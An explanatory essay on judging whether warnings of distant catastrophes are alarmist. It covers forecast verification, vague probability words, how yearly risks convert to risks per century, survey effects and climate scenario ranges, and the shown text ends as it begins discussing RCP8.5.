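# How to judge whether a warning about a distant catastrophe is alarmist

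## What makes a warning alarmist

A warning is alarmist if it claims that a catastrophe is more likely, more severe or nearer than the evidence available at the time supports. People warn of many catastrophes that may be years or decades away, such as a much hotter climate, a new epidemic, nuclear war, famine or artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Readers usually have to judge these warnings long before the outcome is known. Whether a warning is alarmist does not depend on the character of the person who makes it or on whether the catastrophe eventually happens.

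The news outlet Grist traces the word "alarmist" to the 1790s, when the philosopher Edmund Burke, an opponent of the French Revolution, urged his side to remain "vigorous alarmists", meaning people who raise the alarm. Today the word is an insult that suggests somebody who spreads needless panic. In June 2020 President Donald Trump called Anthony Fauci, the leading infectious-disease expert in the United States, an alarmist, and Fauci replied that he was a realist. Neither label shows whether Fauci's statements about the epidemic matched the evidence available at the time.

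### How a warning can exaggerate

*Democratic Alarmism* (Pearson, 2026), a paper in political theory, sorts exaggerations by what they distort. A leader can overstate a threat's severity, for instance by telling the public that a virus has a death rate of 5% while believing the figure is nearer 1%. A leader can overstate its nearness, either in space (claiming an invading army is closer than it is) or in time (claiming the effects of global warming will arrive sooner than experts expect). A leader can also overstate its probability, in the extreme case by presenting something merely possible as inevitable unless a certain policy is adopted immediately.

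A speaker can inflate a probability without giving a false number, or any number, by describing the worst case in detail and leaving out how likely the milder outcomes are. Pearson draws here on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people greatly overestimate the likelihood of a worst case if it is shocking enough.

A warning can also distort the severity of a danger by leaving out facts. Intemann (2020), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, discusses a 1995 press release from the American Heart Association about calcium channel blockers, a group of drugs for high blood pressure. News services reported that the drugs might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%. The studies had found a danger, but they covered only short-acting versions of the drugs, at higher doses than normal, and the risk was mainly to patients who already had heart disease. The release and the news story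 left this out, so the warning overstated the danger to most of the people who heard it, even though neither misreported a finding. Some patients stopped taking their medication.

Pearson distinguishes inventing a threat from inflating one. The Roman historian Livy praised Numa, an early king of Rome, for inventing frightening myths about the gods to keep his subjects orderly. Pearson also counts as invention real dangers that a leader provokes on purpose, such as the military conflict over Taiwan that Mao Zedong sought in order to spread fear. A provoked crisis does not fit the definition of an alarmist warning well, because the danger is by then real and a warning about it may be accurate, even though the leader deceives people about who caused it.

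### Exaggeration in a good cause

Several serious thinkers hold that governments should sometimes exaggerate because the public pays too little attention to some dangers. According to Pearson, the international relations scholar John Mearsheimer thinks leaders inflate a threat when they see a serious danger that the public does not see and cannot be made to appreciate through honest talk. His examples are mostly military. Sunstein bases his argument on what he calls probability neglect. Even when people have accurate figures, they fear plane crashes too much and the diseases caused by a poor diet too little. A government that wants public fear to match the real danger may therefore have to use worst cases and dramatic images, especially where an industry such as tobacco is making opposing emotional appeals. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wants political fear to rest on facts, but she too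 would allow a politician to call a hurricane a "monster storm" if that gets people to evacuate.

The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* describes an optimism bias, which leads some people to think they are unusually immune to serious risks, and an availability bias, which leads them to judge a danger by whether similar events come to mind. Both biases make people likely to underestimate a catastrophe with no remembered precedent.

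The main objection to exaggeration is that it deceives the people the speaker wants to protect. Voters who decide on inflated figures are not really deciding for themselves, and Mearsheimer himself calls the practice "antidemocratic at its core". When people discover the lies, they also trust the next warning less. Leaders who inflate threats to gain power profess good intentions too, and may even believe in them.

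Pearson thinks consent can justify well-meant exaggeration. Individuals can't usefully agree to be deceived, because they would then discount the message. A randomly selected panel of citizens could agree for them, after hearing from independent experts and promising secrecy. This might make the practice more democratic, but people would still be told 5% when the evidence supports 1%. Exaggeration misleads them just as much when the motive is kind as when it is selfish, so it is alarmist either way. Some of what Sunstein and Nussbaum defend may not be exaggeration, though, because a vivid picture of a flooded street doesn't overstate the risk when it appears next to an honest statement of the odds.

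### Judging the claim apart from the person

Pearson measures exaggeration against what the speaker believes. That suits a study of political deception, but it is less useful to readers of a warning, who cannot check the speaker's beliefs. It would also mean that people who exaggerate sincerely are never alarmist. Intemann gives more weight to the evidence. On this account, alarmism is the pessimistic counterpart of hype, and a scientist or journalist can be alarmist without meaning to mislead anybody or saying anything strictly false.

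The motive behind a warning is little help in judging whether it is alarmist. A frightened scientist may sincerely overstate a danger, and a company that sells flood insurance may be right about the risk of floods.

Intemann describes a dispute in which both sides had reasonable arguments. In 1998 the reproductive biologist Patricia Hunt noticed that the eggs of healthy mice in her laboratory were deteriorating. She traced the damage to their plastic cages and water bottles, which were leaching bisphenol A (BPA) because someone had washed them with the wrong detergent. Manufacturers then used BPA in baby bottles. Hunt and others warned the public and regulators, and industry representatives called them alarmists. The industry had money at stake, but its criticism had some merit, because a very limited study in mice is weak evidence about people. The industry relied on studies that found BPA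 toxic only at very high doses, but those studies had not looked for changes to cells or the reproductive system. Hunt thought it better to risk being alarmist than to risk widespread harm to children.

Intemann argues that whether she was alarmist depends partly on a value judgement, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, and less is needed when infants might be gravely harmed. This is persuasive when a speaker can only say yes or no. When the speaker can give odds, it seems clearer to separate how probable the harm is from how probable it has to be before somebody should act. The 1998 evidence supported the claim that BPA damages mouse eggs and might do the same in people, but not the claim that it was already harming babies, however good the reasons for taking it out of their bottles.

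A warning should be judged against the evidence available when it was made. That includes anything the warner could have looked up, even if they didn't, but excludes later discoveries. The outcome is a poor substitute for this evidence. If someone forecasts the roll of a fair die, a one-in-six chance of a six is right and a certain six is wrong, whichever number comes up.

### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

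The boy in the old fable lied about the wolf. Grace observes in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that "crying wolf" no longer implies lying, and now means being openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) retells the fable with a boy who shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing, and conclude that his probabilities are wrong and that he is an alarmist. The next day only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all.

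The arithmetic is on the boy's side. Suppose that 5% is exactly right each time and that the warnings are independent, so that one quiet night changes nothing about the next. The chance that a single warning passes without a wolf is 0.95. The chance that ten in a row do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Suppose a boy warns of a wolf ten times, and each time he is right that there is a 5% chance one will come. If the chances are independent, all ten warnings will be false alarms about 60% of the time. A false alarm is a warning whose feared event did not happen, and it may still have been justified when the boy gave it.

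The villagers also can't learn much from ten quiet nights in a row. If the boy's 5% warnings are right, such a run has a probability of about 60%. If the true chance were only 1%, the probability would be about 90%, just one and a half times as high. The villagers would need 59 quiet nights in a row before the probability of the run, given a 5% chance each night, fell below one in twenty. If the boy had been saying 50%, ten quiet nights would have a chance of about one in a thousand, and the villagers could fairly call him alarmist.

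Real warnings are often not independent, because they share a premise. If all ten of the boy's warnings rest on one doubtful belief, such as that a wolf has moved into the forest, ten quiet nights may provide little more evidence than one.

Woods applies the parable to epidemics. SARS did not become a global pandemic, many people decided that such warnings were overblown, and then COVID-19 arrived. (She also lists the H1N1 flu, less aptly, since that virus did spread around the world in 2009.)

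In a comment on the parable, Michael Plant pointed out that a boy who says every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening differs from one who shouts "wolf!" whenever he thinks the chance is 5% or more. People ignore the shouting boy for the same reason they ignore car alarms. The two boys may have the same evidence and the same string of false alarms, but the one who shouts has claimed far more than he knows.

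People can also use the parable to excuse warnings that don't come true. Grace, who thinks people should give more low-probability warnings, admits that nobody wants to grant the alarmist "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms". She proposes collecting many predictions from the same person or movement and scoring them.

### Warned or not, happened or not

Weather forecasters have a name for each of the four possible outcomes: a warning with or without the event, and no warning with or without the event. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) illustrates them with Sergeant John Finley's nineteenth-century tornado forecasts for regions of the United States.

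| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | Hit: 28 | False alarm: 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | Miss: 23 | Correct rejection: 2,680 |

Finley announced that 96.6% of his tornado forecasts were correct. In 1884, a critic named Gilbert pointed out that Finley could have reached 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Finley would then have raised no false alarms, but he would have missed all 51 tornadoes.

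A tornado followed 28 of Finley's 100 warnings and fewer than 1% of his all-clears, so the warnings carried real information even though 72 were false alarms. If he had given a 28% chance of a tornado in each warning, his record would have matched his forecasts. By simply forecasting "tornado", he claimed more than he could know. Plant makes the same point about the shouting boy.

For large catastrophes, "miss" needs a slightly broader meaning. It covers a disaster that nobody warned of and one that followed an ignored warning. The ignored warning would count as a hit in a table like Finley's, but here it counts as a miss because it protected no one.

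### Forecasts, projections and other terms

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable it is, all things considered, such as "There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow."

A projection is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of the country's annual output in 2026 to 120% in 2036 if tax and spending laws generally stay the same. If Congress raises taxes next year and the debt stays lower, that will not make the projection wrong. The IPCC (2024), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, likewise says in its glossary that projections, unlike predictions, are conditional on assumptions "that may or may not be realised".

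A scenario is one internally consistent set of such assumptions, usually with no probability attached. One example is a world that keeps burning coal, grows richer and passes no new climate laws. This is called a baseline scenario because it assumes no new action against the danger. According to the IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Much exaggeration comes from writers dropping the "if" from a projection and presenting the rest as a forecast.

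Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated at the 70% level if it rains on about seven in ten of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. In Finley's data, tornadoes followed 51 of 2,803 forecasts, or about 1.8%. Anyone who hears that a tornado is coming can start from that figure and ask what the forecaster knows that should change it.

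### Four verdicts

If the best evidence so far points to a death rate of about 1% among people infected with a new virus, a warning that it kills roughly one in a hundred of them is supported. A warning that it kills one in twenty is overstated, and therefore alarmist, while a warning that it kills one in a thousand is understated.

A warning can be alarmist in one part and not in another, since someone may be right about how bad a danger is but wrong about how soon it will come. Judging whether a warning is alarmist also doesn't settle how to respond, because a well-supported warning about a very unlikely catastrophe may or may not justify an expensive response.

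Understatement deserves as much suspicion as exaggeration. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 people and found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected to be blamed as alarmists if nothing happened. Local policymakers and AI researchers showed the same reluctance. The studies relied largely on imagined situations, so they are better evidence that people have this motive than of how many real warnings they withhold. A 2012 study of climate scientists' actual projections, co-written by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and reported by Grist, found that they had tended to underestimate the effects of warming. The study attributed this to the pressure on scientists to appear objective.

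The remaining verdict is that a warning is too vague to judge. "This virus could be devastating" is too vague because no death toll would contradict it. So is "there will eventually be a wolf attack", which a commenter on Grace's essay offers as a typical prediction of its kind.

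## Restating the warning as a claim that can be checked

Readers can often make a vague warning checkable by rewriting it as a claim with four parts: an outcome, a date, a probability and a condition. The outcome is the feared event, described precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened. The date is the time by which it would happen, and the probability is how likely the speaker thinks it is. The condition is whatever the speaker takes for granted, such as a certain path of emissions or the lack of a vaccine. A part that is missing from a news story may be in its source, but if it isn't there either, the speaker has claimed less than it seems.

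The headline "Bird flu could kill up to 7.4 million people" is invented, but its number comes from a real estimate. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) describes how in 2004 Marty Meltzer, a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), entered a set of assumptions into a program called FluAid. On those assumptions, a flu pandemic that was not very severe would kill between 2 million and 7.4 million people. The media widely reported this as the number of deaths that the CDC "predicted" from bird flu.

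| | In the headline | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Up to 7.4 million deaths | 2 million to 7.4 million deaths |
| Date | None | None |
| Probability | "Could" | None |
| Condition | None | A pandemic begins, is not very severe and otherwise fits the assumptions |

To match the model, the headline would read, "If a bird flu pandemic begins and is fairly mild, it will kill between 2 million and 7.4 million people." That is a projection, and a forecast would also need a date and a probability. For instance, it might read, "There is a 10% chance that such a pandemic will begin by 2014, and if it does, it will kill between 2 million and 7.4 million people." The 10% is made up, and anyone publishing such a forecast would need evidence for the probability.

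By leaving out the "if", the original headline makes the deaths sound much more likely than the model could show. But "up to" makes 7.4 million sound like the worst that could happen, when a severe pandemic might kill many more.

The outcome needs to be defined as carefully as its probability. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) cites an IPCC statement that a "large abrupt transition" in the circulation of the Atlantic Ocean is very unlikely this century. Two readers who agree on what "very unlikely" means may still disagree about how large and how abrupt the change must be to count.

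"Catastrophe" can also mean very different things. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 but only a 6% chance of human extinction. A journalist who wrote that experts see a 20% chance of "the end of humanity" would be more than tripling their estimate.

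### What "could" and "up to" leave out

"Could" means only that something is neither certain nor impossible. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, spent years trying to get his colleagues to state odds clearly. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he writes that if ten horses start a race, it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs. Kent thought the bare word "possible" was useful when something was important and nobody could estimate its odds. He objected to phrases such as "distinct possibility", which hint at odds without stating any.

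People don't agree on what words like "could" and "might" mean. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials to put a percentage on various expressions. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. There was a clear consensus that "probably" meant around 75%, but none on "could", "might" or "possibly". The most common answer for each of those three was 50%, partly because Wark recorded the midpoint whenever somebody marked a range. A person who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10% to 90% was therefore recorded as answering 50%.

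"Up to" gives the top of a range and leaves out the rest of the range and the chance of reaching the top. "As soon as" gives the earliest date and leaves out the later ones and how likely each is. A scientist who thinks an ice sheet has a 5% chance of collapsing by 2100 and a 50% chance by 2300 can truthfully say it could collapse "as soon as 2100". "Cannot be ruled out" is true of anything with a probability above zero.

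Reassuring phrases have similar gaps. "There is no evidence of harm" may mean that researchers looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody looked, as with the studies of BPA that never checked for changes to cells. "Unlikely" can also hide a serious risk. Kent gives the example that if his office wrote that Fidel Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, it would mean about a 25% chance that he would try.

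### How people read "likely" and "very unlikely"

Kent began to worry about such words in 1951, after his office warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. The official was startled when Kent said about 65%, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

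A similar confusion may have helped to cause a military disaster. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

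Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary, in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. Many colleagues laughed at the idea or resisted it. The IPCC later adopted a similar vocabulary, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand these terms as the IPCC intends. They recruited 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability that the scientists had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range next to the phrase in every sentence.

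| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, words only or with a table to look up | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence did not include the numbers, the volunteers' median estimate for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely", and more than three times the IPCC's upper limit for "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. The look-up table helped only slightly.

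To get enough examples, Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four of the sentences in an awkward way. Volunteers had to work out, for instance, how unlikely it was that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. The double negatives may have confused people, but they are probably not the main cause, because the answers didn't differ systematically between sentences that used the same phrase.

The pattern also holds outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people understood the terms as the IPCC meant them, rising to 40% when they also saw the numbers. Budescu thinks the definitions are part of the problem,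 because the IPCC's "very unlikely" means a much lower probability than the same phrase does in ordinary speech.

Describing a risk in words can make an improbable disaster sound too likely and a probable one sound too doubtful. If a scientist follows the official definition and calls a 5% risk "very unlikely", many readers will think the chance is closer to one in three. They will be more alarmed than the evidence justifies, even though the scientist was not alarmist. If the scientist calls a 95% risk "very likely", many readers will not be alarmed enough.

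### What is lost when numbers become words

Some analysts prefer to express probabilities in words because they think numbers would suggest more precision than anybody has. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics. A typical question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

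The researchers first scored the original forecasts using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if the event happens and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if it doesn't. Then they sorted the forecasts into a few broad categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category and scored them again. With three categories, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. This imitates a forecaster who can say only "low", "medium" or "high".

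| Categories | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two (such as "we believe it will" or "won't") | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three (low, medium, high) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven categories from official US guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original errors were small and because a few questions raise the average. Their median loss with two categories was still large, at 142%.

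Ordinary forecasters lost very little accuracy with seven well-defined categories, which supports the case for using words. But the calculation assumes that readers know the midpoint of each category, and the studies of the IPCC's vocabulary show that they don't. In practice, using words probably loses more accuracy than these figures indicate.

Rounding matters most for unlikely catastrophes. With seven equal categories, every probability from 0% to 14% falls into one category, so a 1% risk of nuclear war looks the same as a 12% risk. For forecasts in this range, rounding raised the superforecasters' error by 86% on average. For forecasters as a whole, the median error fell very slightly, which suggests that some of them had been overconfident. The forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell a 2% risk from a 5% risk over fifty years.

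### Converting a yearly risk into a risk per century

A probability means little without a period of time. If the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 0.999. If the risk stays the same every year, the chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.905. The chance of at least one disaster in a century is therefore:

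1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

More generally, a yearly probability *p* becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* years. For small risks, multiplying by the number of years gives nearly the same answer, here 10%, but for larger risks it gives too high a figure. A 1% yearly risk comes to about 63% over a century, not 100%.

The same danger can sound trivial as "one in a thousand a year" and frightening as "almost one in ten over a century", though both are accurate. Comparing two risks requires stating them over the same period.

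The formula works only if the risk is about the same each year. That may be reasonable for asteroid strikes, but it is a poor assumption for a danger that depends on a technology nobody has built yet. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director about a study of people who disagreed sharply about AI. Much of their disagreement was about when a disaster might happen. The worried group put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 about 250 times higher than the sceptics did, but when asked about a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%.

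### Where the number comes from

The next step is to find out where the probability came from. Some probabilities are based on counts. In 2016, The Atlantic put the yearly chance of dying in a car crash at about one in 9,395, a figure anyone can check against death records. Others come from models, like the flu deaths Meltzer calculated, and depend on the modeller's inputs. Others are people's judgements, collected in surveys and tournaments. Some are assumptions a researcher made to calculate something else.

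Counting past cases works well for estimating the probability of common events, but there are no past human extinctions to count. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* explains that researchers instead use methods such as opinion polls, simplified models and fault trees, which are diagrams of how several failures could combine. A survey's results depend partly on who answered. In the institute's tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts could still be right, but their answers may not represent those of experts in general.

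Sandman traces how people came to treat an assumption as an estimate. For the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern and his team had to decide how much weight to give people in the far future. They assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would die out, and gave later generations slightly less weight because those generations might never exist. At that rate, the wellbeing of people a century from now counts for about 90% as much as that of people today. Stern needed a number for this purpose and did not claim to have measured the risk of extinction.

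In 2016 the Global Priorities Project published a report on global catastrophes. In the main text, it wrote that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. In a large pull-quote, it went further, calling the figure an "estimate" and adding that, if this was correct, the average person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

The Atlantic then built an article around the comparison, headlined "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely". The arithmetic was sound and even cautious, since 0.1% a year is roughly ten times the yearly risk of dying in a crash. But the article's subtitle left out the "if", and readers were no longer told that the 0.1% had begun as an assumption.

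A critic on Tumblr traced the number to its source. The Global Priorities Project published a correction with a link to the critic's post, and got The Atlantic to correct its article too. The Atlantic's correction made a new mistake by describing the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year, which is 1%, ten times too high.

The original article was alarmist because it presented a probability that no evidence supported. That doesn't show that 0.1% is too high. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.08% a year if the risk is constant. The median superforecaster said 1%, or about 0.013% a year, which is close to the risk of dying in a car crash. These figures are only opinions, but they are estimates of how likely extinction is.

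### Very small probabilities depend on how you ask

Most people have little practice with probabilities below 1%. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, gives the example of a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger remembers it, Khan said she had to be an optimist and then suggested "maybe like 15%", though most people would not board a plane with that chance of crashing.

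An experiment by the institute shows how unstable such answers can be. It asked several hundred members of the public, recruited online, how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. They said 5%. The institute then went back to the same people, showed them eight or ten known probabilities in the form "1 in X", such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked again. This time the median answer was 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the second answer was 750,000 times lower than the first.

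The cause of the drop is unclear because the second version changed both the format and the examples. In comments on the institute's announcement, one reader suspected the format, because people are used to seeing percentages for fairly likely things, such as election results, and "1 in a million" for things like winning the lottery. Another thought the examples mattered more and suggested showing people the same list in percentages.

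A follow-up partly supports the second explanation. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" and picked whichever number seemed to express it. If so, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is good evidence of how likely they thought extinction was.

Comparisons can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. One lucky guess proves little, but it shows why the lower answer in the public survey isn't necessarily the distorted one.

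As of September 2024, the institute had not run the same experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that even a smaller effect could matter a lot, for instance if it reduced the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000.

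The wording of a question can affect experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) describes a survey in which AI researchers answered questions about future progress in two forms. In one, they gave the year by which an event would have, say, a 50% chance of having happened. In the other, they gave the probability that it would have happened by a specified year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers for every event in the survey. The researchers who ran the survey dealt with the discrepancy by averaging the two sets of answers.

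The "1 in X" format can also mislead people who are comparing risks. They sometimes think a 1 in 700 risk is greater than a 1 in 500 risk, because 700 is the bigger number. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) therefore advises writers not to use this format for comparisons. The same risks are easier to compare when written as 20 in 10,000 and about 14 in 10,000.

### Why the average expert and the typical expert disagree

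News stories often report what "experts" think as a single number, which may be the mean (the sum of the answers divided by the number of people) or the median (the middle answer when they are put in order). The two can be far apart for small probabilities.

Suppose nine experts say there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe and one says 71%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 8%. Because a probability can't go below zero, someone who thinks the risk is negligible can lower the mean only a little, while one very worried person can raise it a lot. The same gap appeared in real forecasts in July 2019, when users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for the chance that no humans would be alive in 2100.

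The median better describes what a typical expert thinks, and a few careless or extreme answers hardly affect it. But it would stay at 1% even if the tenth expert had excellent reasons for saying 71%. The mean is more useful to someone who has to make a decision and thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because it includes the worried expert's estimate. A writer can alarm people by quoting the mean, or reassure them by quoting the median, without saying which one it is, so an honest report would give both or show the full spread of answers.

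A survey's margin of error can also mislead. Some of the tournament's estimates had fairly narrow 95% confidence intervals, which one reader of the announcement took as a sign of surprising certainty. Another reader pointed out that the intervals showed only how precisely the survey had measured the median opinion. Even if a survey establishes very precisely that the typical expert says 1%, the experts may all be wrong.

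### Questions to ask about a headline

- What exactly would have to happen for the warning to come true, and by when?
- How likely is it, as a number? If there is only a word, does the source define it?
- What does the warning take for granted?
- If the headline contains "up to" or "as soon as", what are the middle and the other end of the range?
- Is the probability per year, per century or over some other period?
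- Did somebody count it, model it, ask people for it or assume it?
- If it comes from a survey, who answered, how did the question ask for the probability, and is the result a mean or a median?

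## Reading projection ranges and worst-case scenarios

Hausfather (2026) estimates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that if governments keep the climate policies they had in 2025, the world in 2100 will probably be between 2.2°C and 3.9°C hotter than in the late nineteenth century. A range like this depends on three choices: how much greenhouse gas to assume people will emit, how to model the climate's response, and which part of the results to show. A headline can mislead by leaving out any of these choices.

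### The layers inside a range

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research groups around the world run the same scenarios through their climate models and compare the results. Its seventh round, CMIP7, uses seven new scenarios, and the IPCC will draw on the results in its next report. Hausfather, a climate scientist, ran all seven through a simple climate model called FaIR to get an early estimate of how much warming they would cause.

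| Scenario | What it assumes | Middle estimate for 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies, and emissions are as high as is plausible | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| High-to-low | High emissions until mid-century, then very fast cuts | 2.8°C | 2.1–4.0°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | 2.3°C | 1.7–3.3°C |
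| Low | Fast cuts that will probably keep warming below 2°C | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Low-to-negative | Later cuts, then massive removal of carbon dioxide from the air | 1.7°C | 1.2–2.5°C |
| Very low | The fastest cuts that are plausible | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

The rows differ because each assumes people will act differently. Each row gives a range of warming because scientists don't know exactly how strongly greenhouse gases heat the planet or how much carbon dioxide the oceans and forests will go on absorbing. Hausfather therefore used 841 versions of the model, each with different settings that fit the evidence. Under the medium scenario, 5% of the versions gave less than 2.2°C of warming and 5% gave more than 3.9°C.

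The choice of percentiles can make scientists look more or less certain than they are. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) illustrates warming under its new scenarios with bands that run from the 33rd to the 67th percentile. These bands cover only the middle third of the results, so the outcome is twice as likely to fall outside them as inside. Hausfather's ranges cover nine-tenths of the results. Someone who compared the two charts without reading the captions might think one group knew far more than the other.

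The chance of reaching a given level of warming also depends on the projection's final year. Under the medium scenario, the chance of at least 4°C of warming is about 3% by 2100 but about 25% by 2150, because temperatures keep rising as long as people add carbon dioxide to the air.

### Why the spread across scenarios is not a set of odds

The middle estimates in the table run from 1.6°C to 3.3°C, but that doesn't make an outcome near the centre the most likely, because nobody drew the seven scenarios at random from all possible futures. Three of them describe fast emissions cuts because governments want to know what it would take to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. One of those three, low-to-negative, was included partly so that researchers can study whether warming is reversible.

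The seven middle estimates average 2.34°C. If the designers had left out the low-to-negative scenario, the average would be 2.45°C, so the "expected" warming would be about a tenth of a degree higher without any change in the real future.

Van Vuuren and his colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios. They require only that each one is plausible, meaning that its chance of happening is not negligible. They expect the high and very low scenarios to be less likely than the ones in between, but they don't say by how much. Other researchers have tried to estimate the odds of different emissions paths. Van Vuuren and his colleagues find this work useful but think it depends on too many subjective judgements that other experts don't share. They also warn that the real future might fall outside the range, so emissions could exceed those in the top scenario.

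Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, recount a dispute from the late 1990s, when the IPCC was preparing new scenarios. The climate expert Stephen Schneider wanted the IPCC to include probabilities, because policy analysts would otherwise have to guess them. His opponents replied that nobody could know the odds of an emissions path a century ahead, and that giving numbers would mislead people into thinking somebody did. Pielke and Ritchie think both sides had good arguments. The IPCC left the probabilities out, and many readers later guessed them, as Schneider had feared.

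The range within a single scenario is closer to a real probability, but it applies only if the scenario comes true. Until 2026 the top scenario was SSP5-8.5, with a middle estimate of 4.7°C in 2100, which means that about half of the model versions gave more than that. Suppose the world had a 2% chance of following that path (the 2% is made up). The scenario would then add only one percentage point to the overall chance of exceeding 4.7°C:

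0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

A writer who leaves out the "if" turns that 1% into 50%.

### What RCP8.5 was for

SSP5-8.5 succeeded RCP8.5, which is probably the most widely misunderstood scenario in climate science. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

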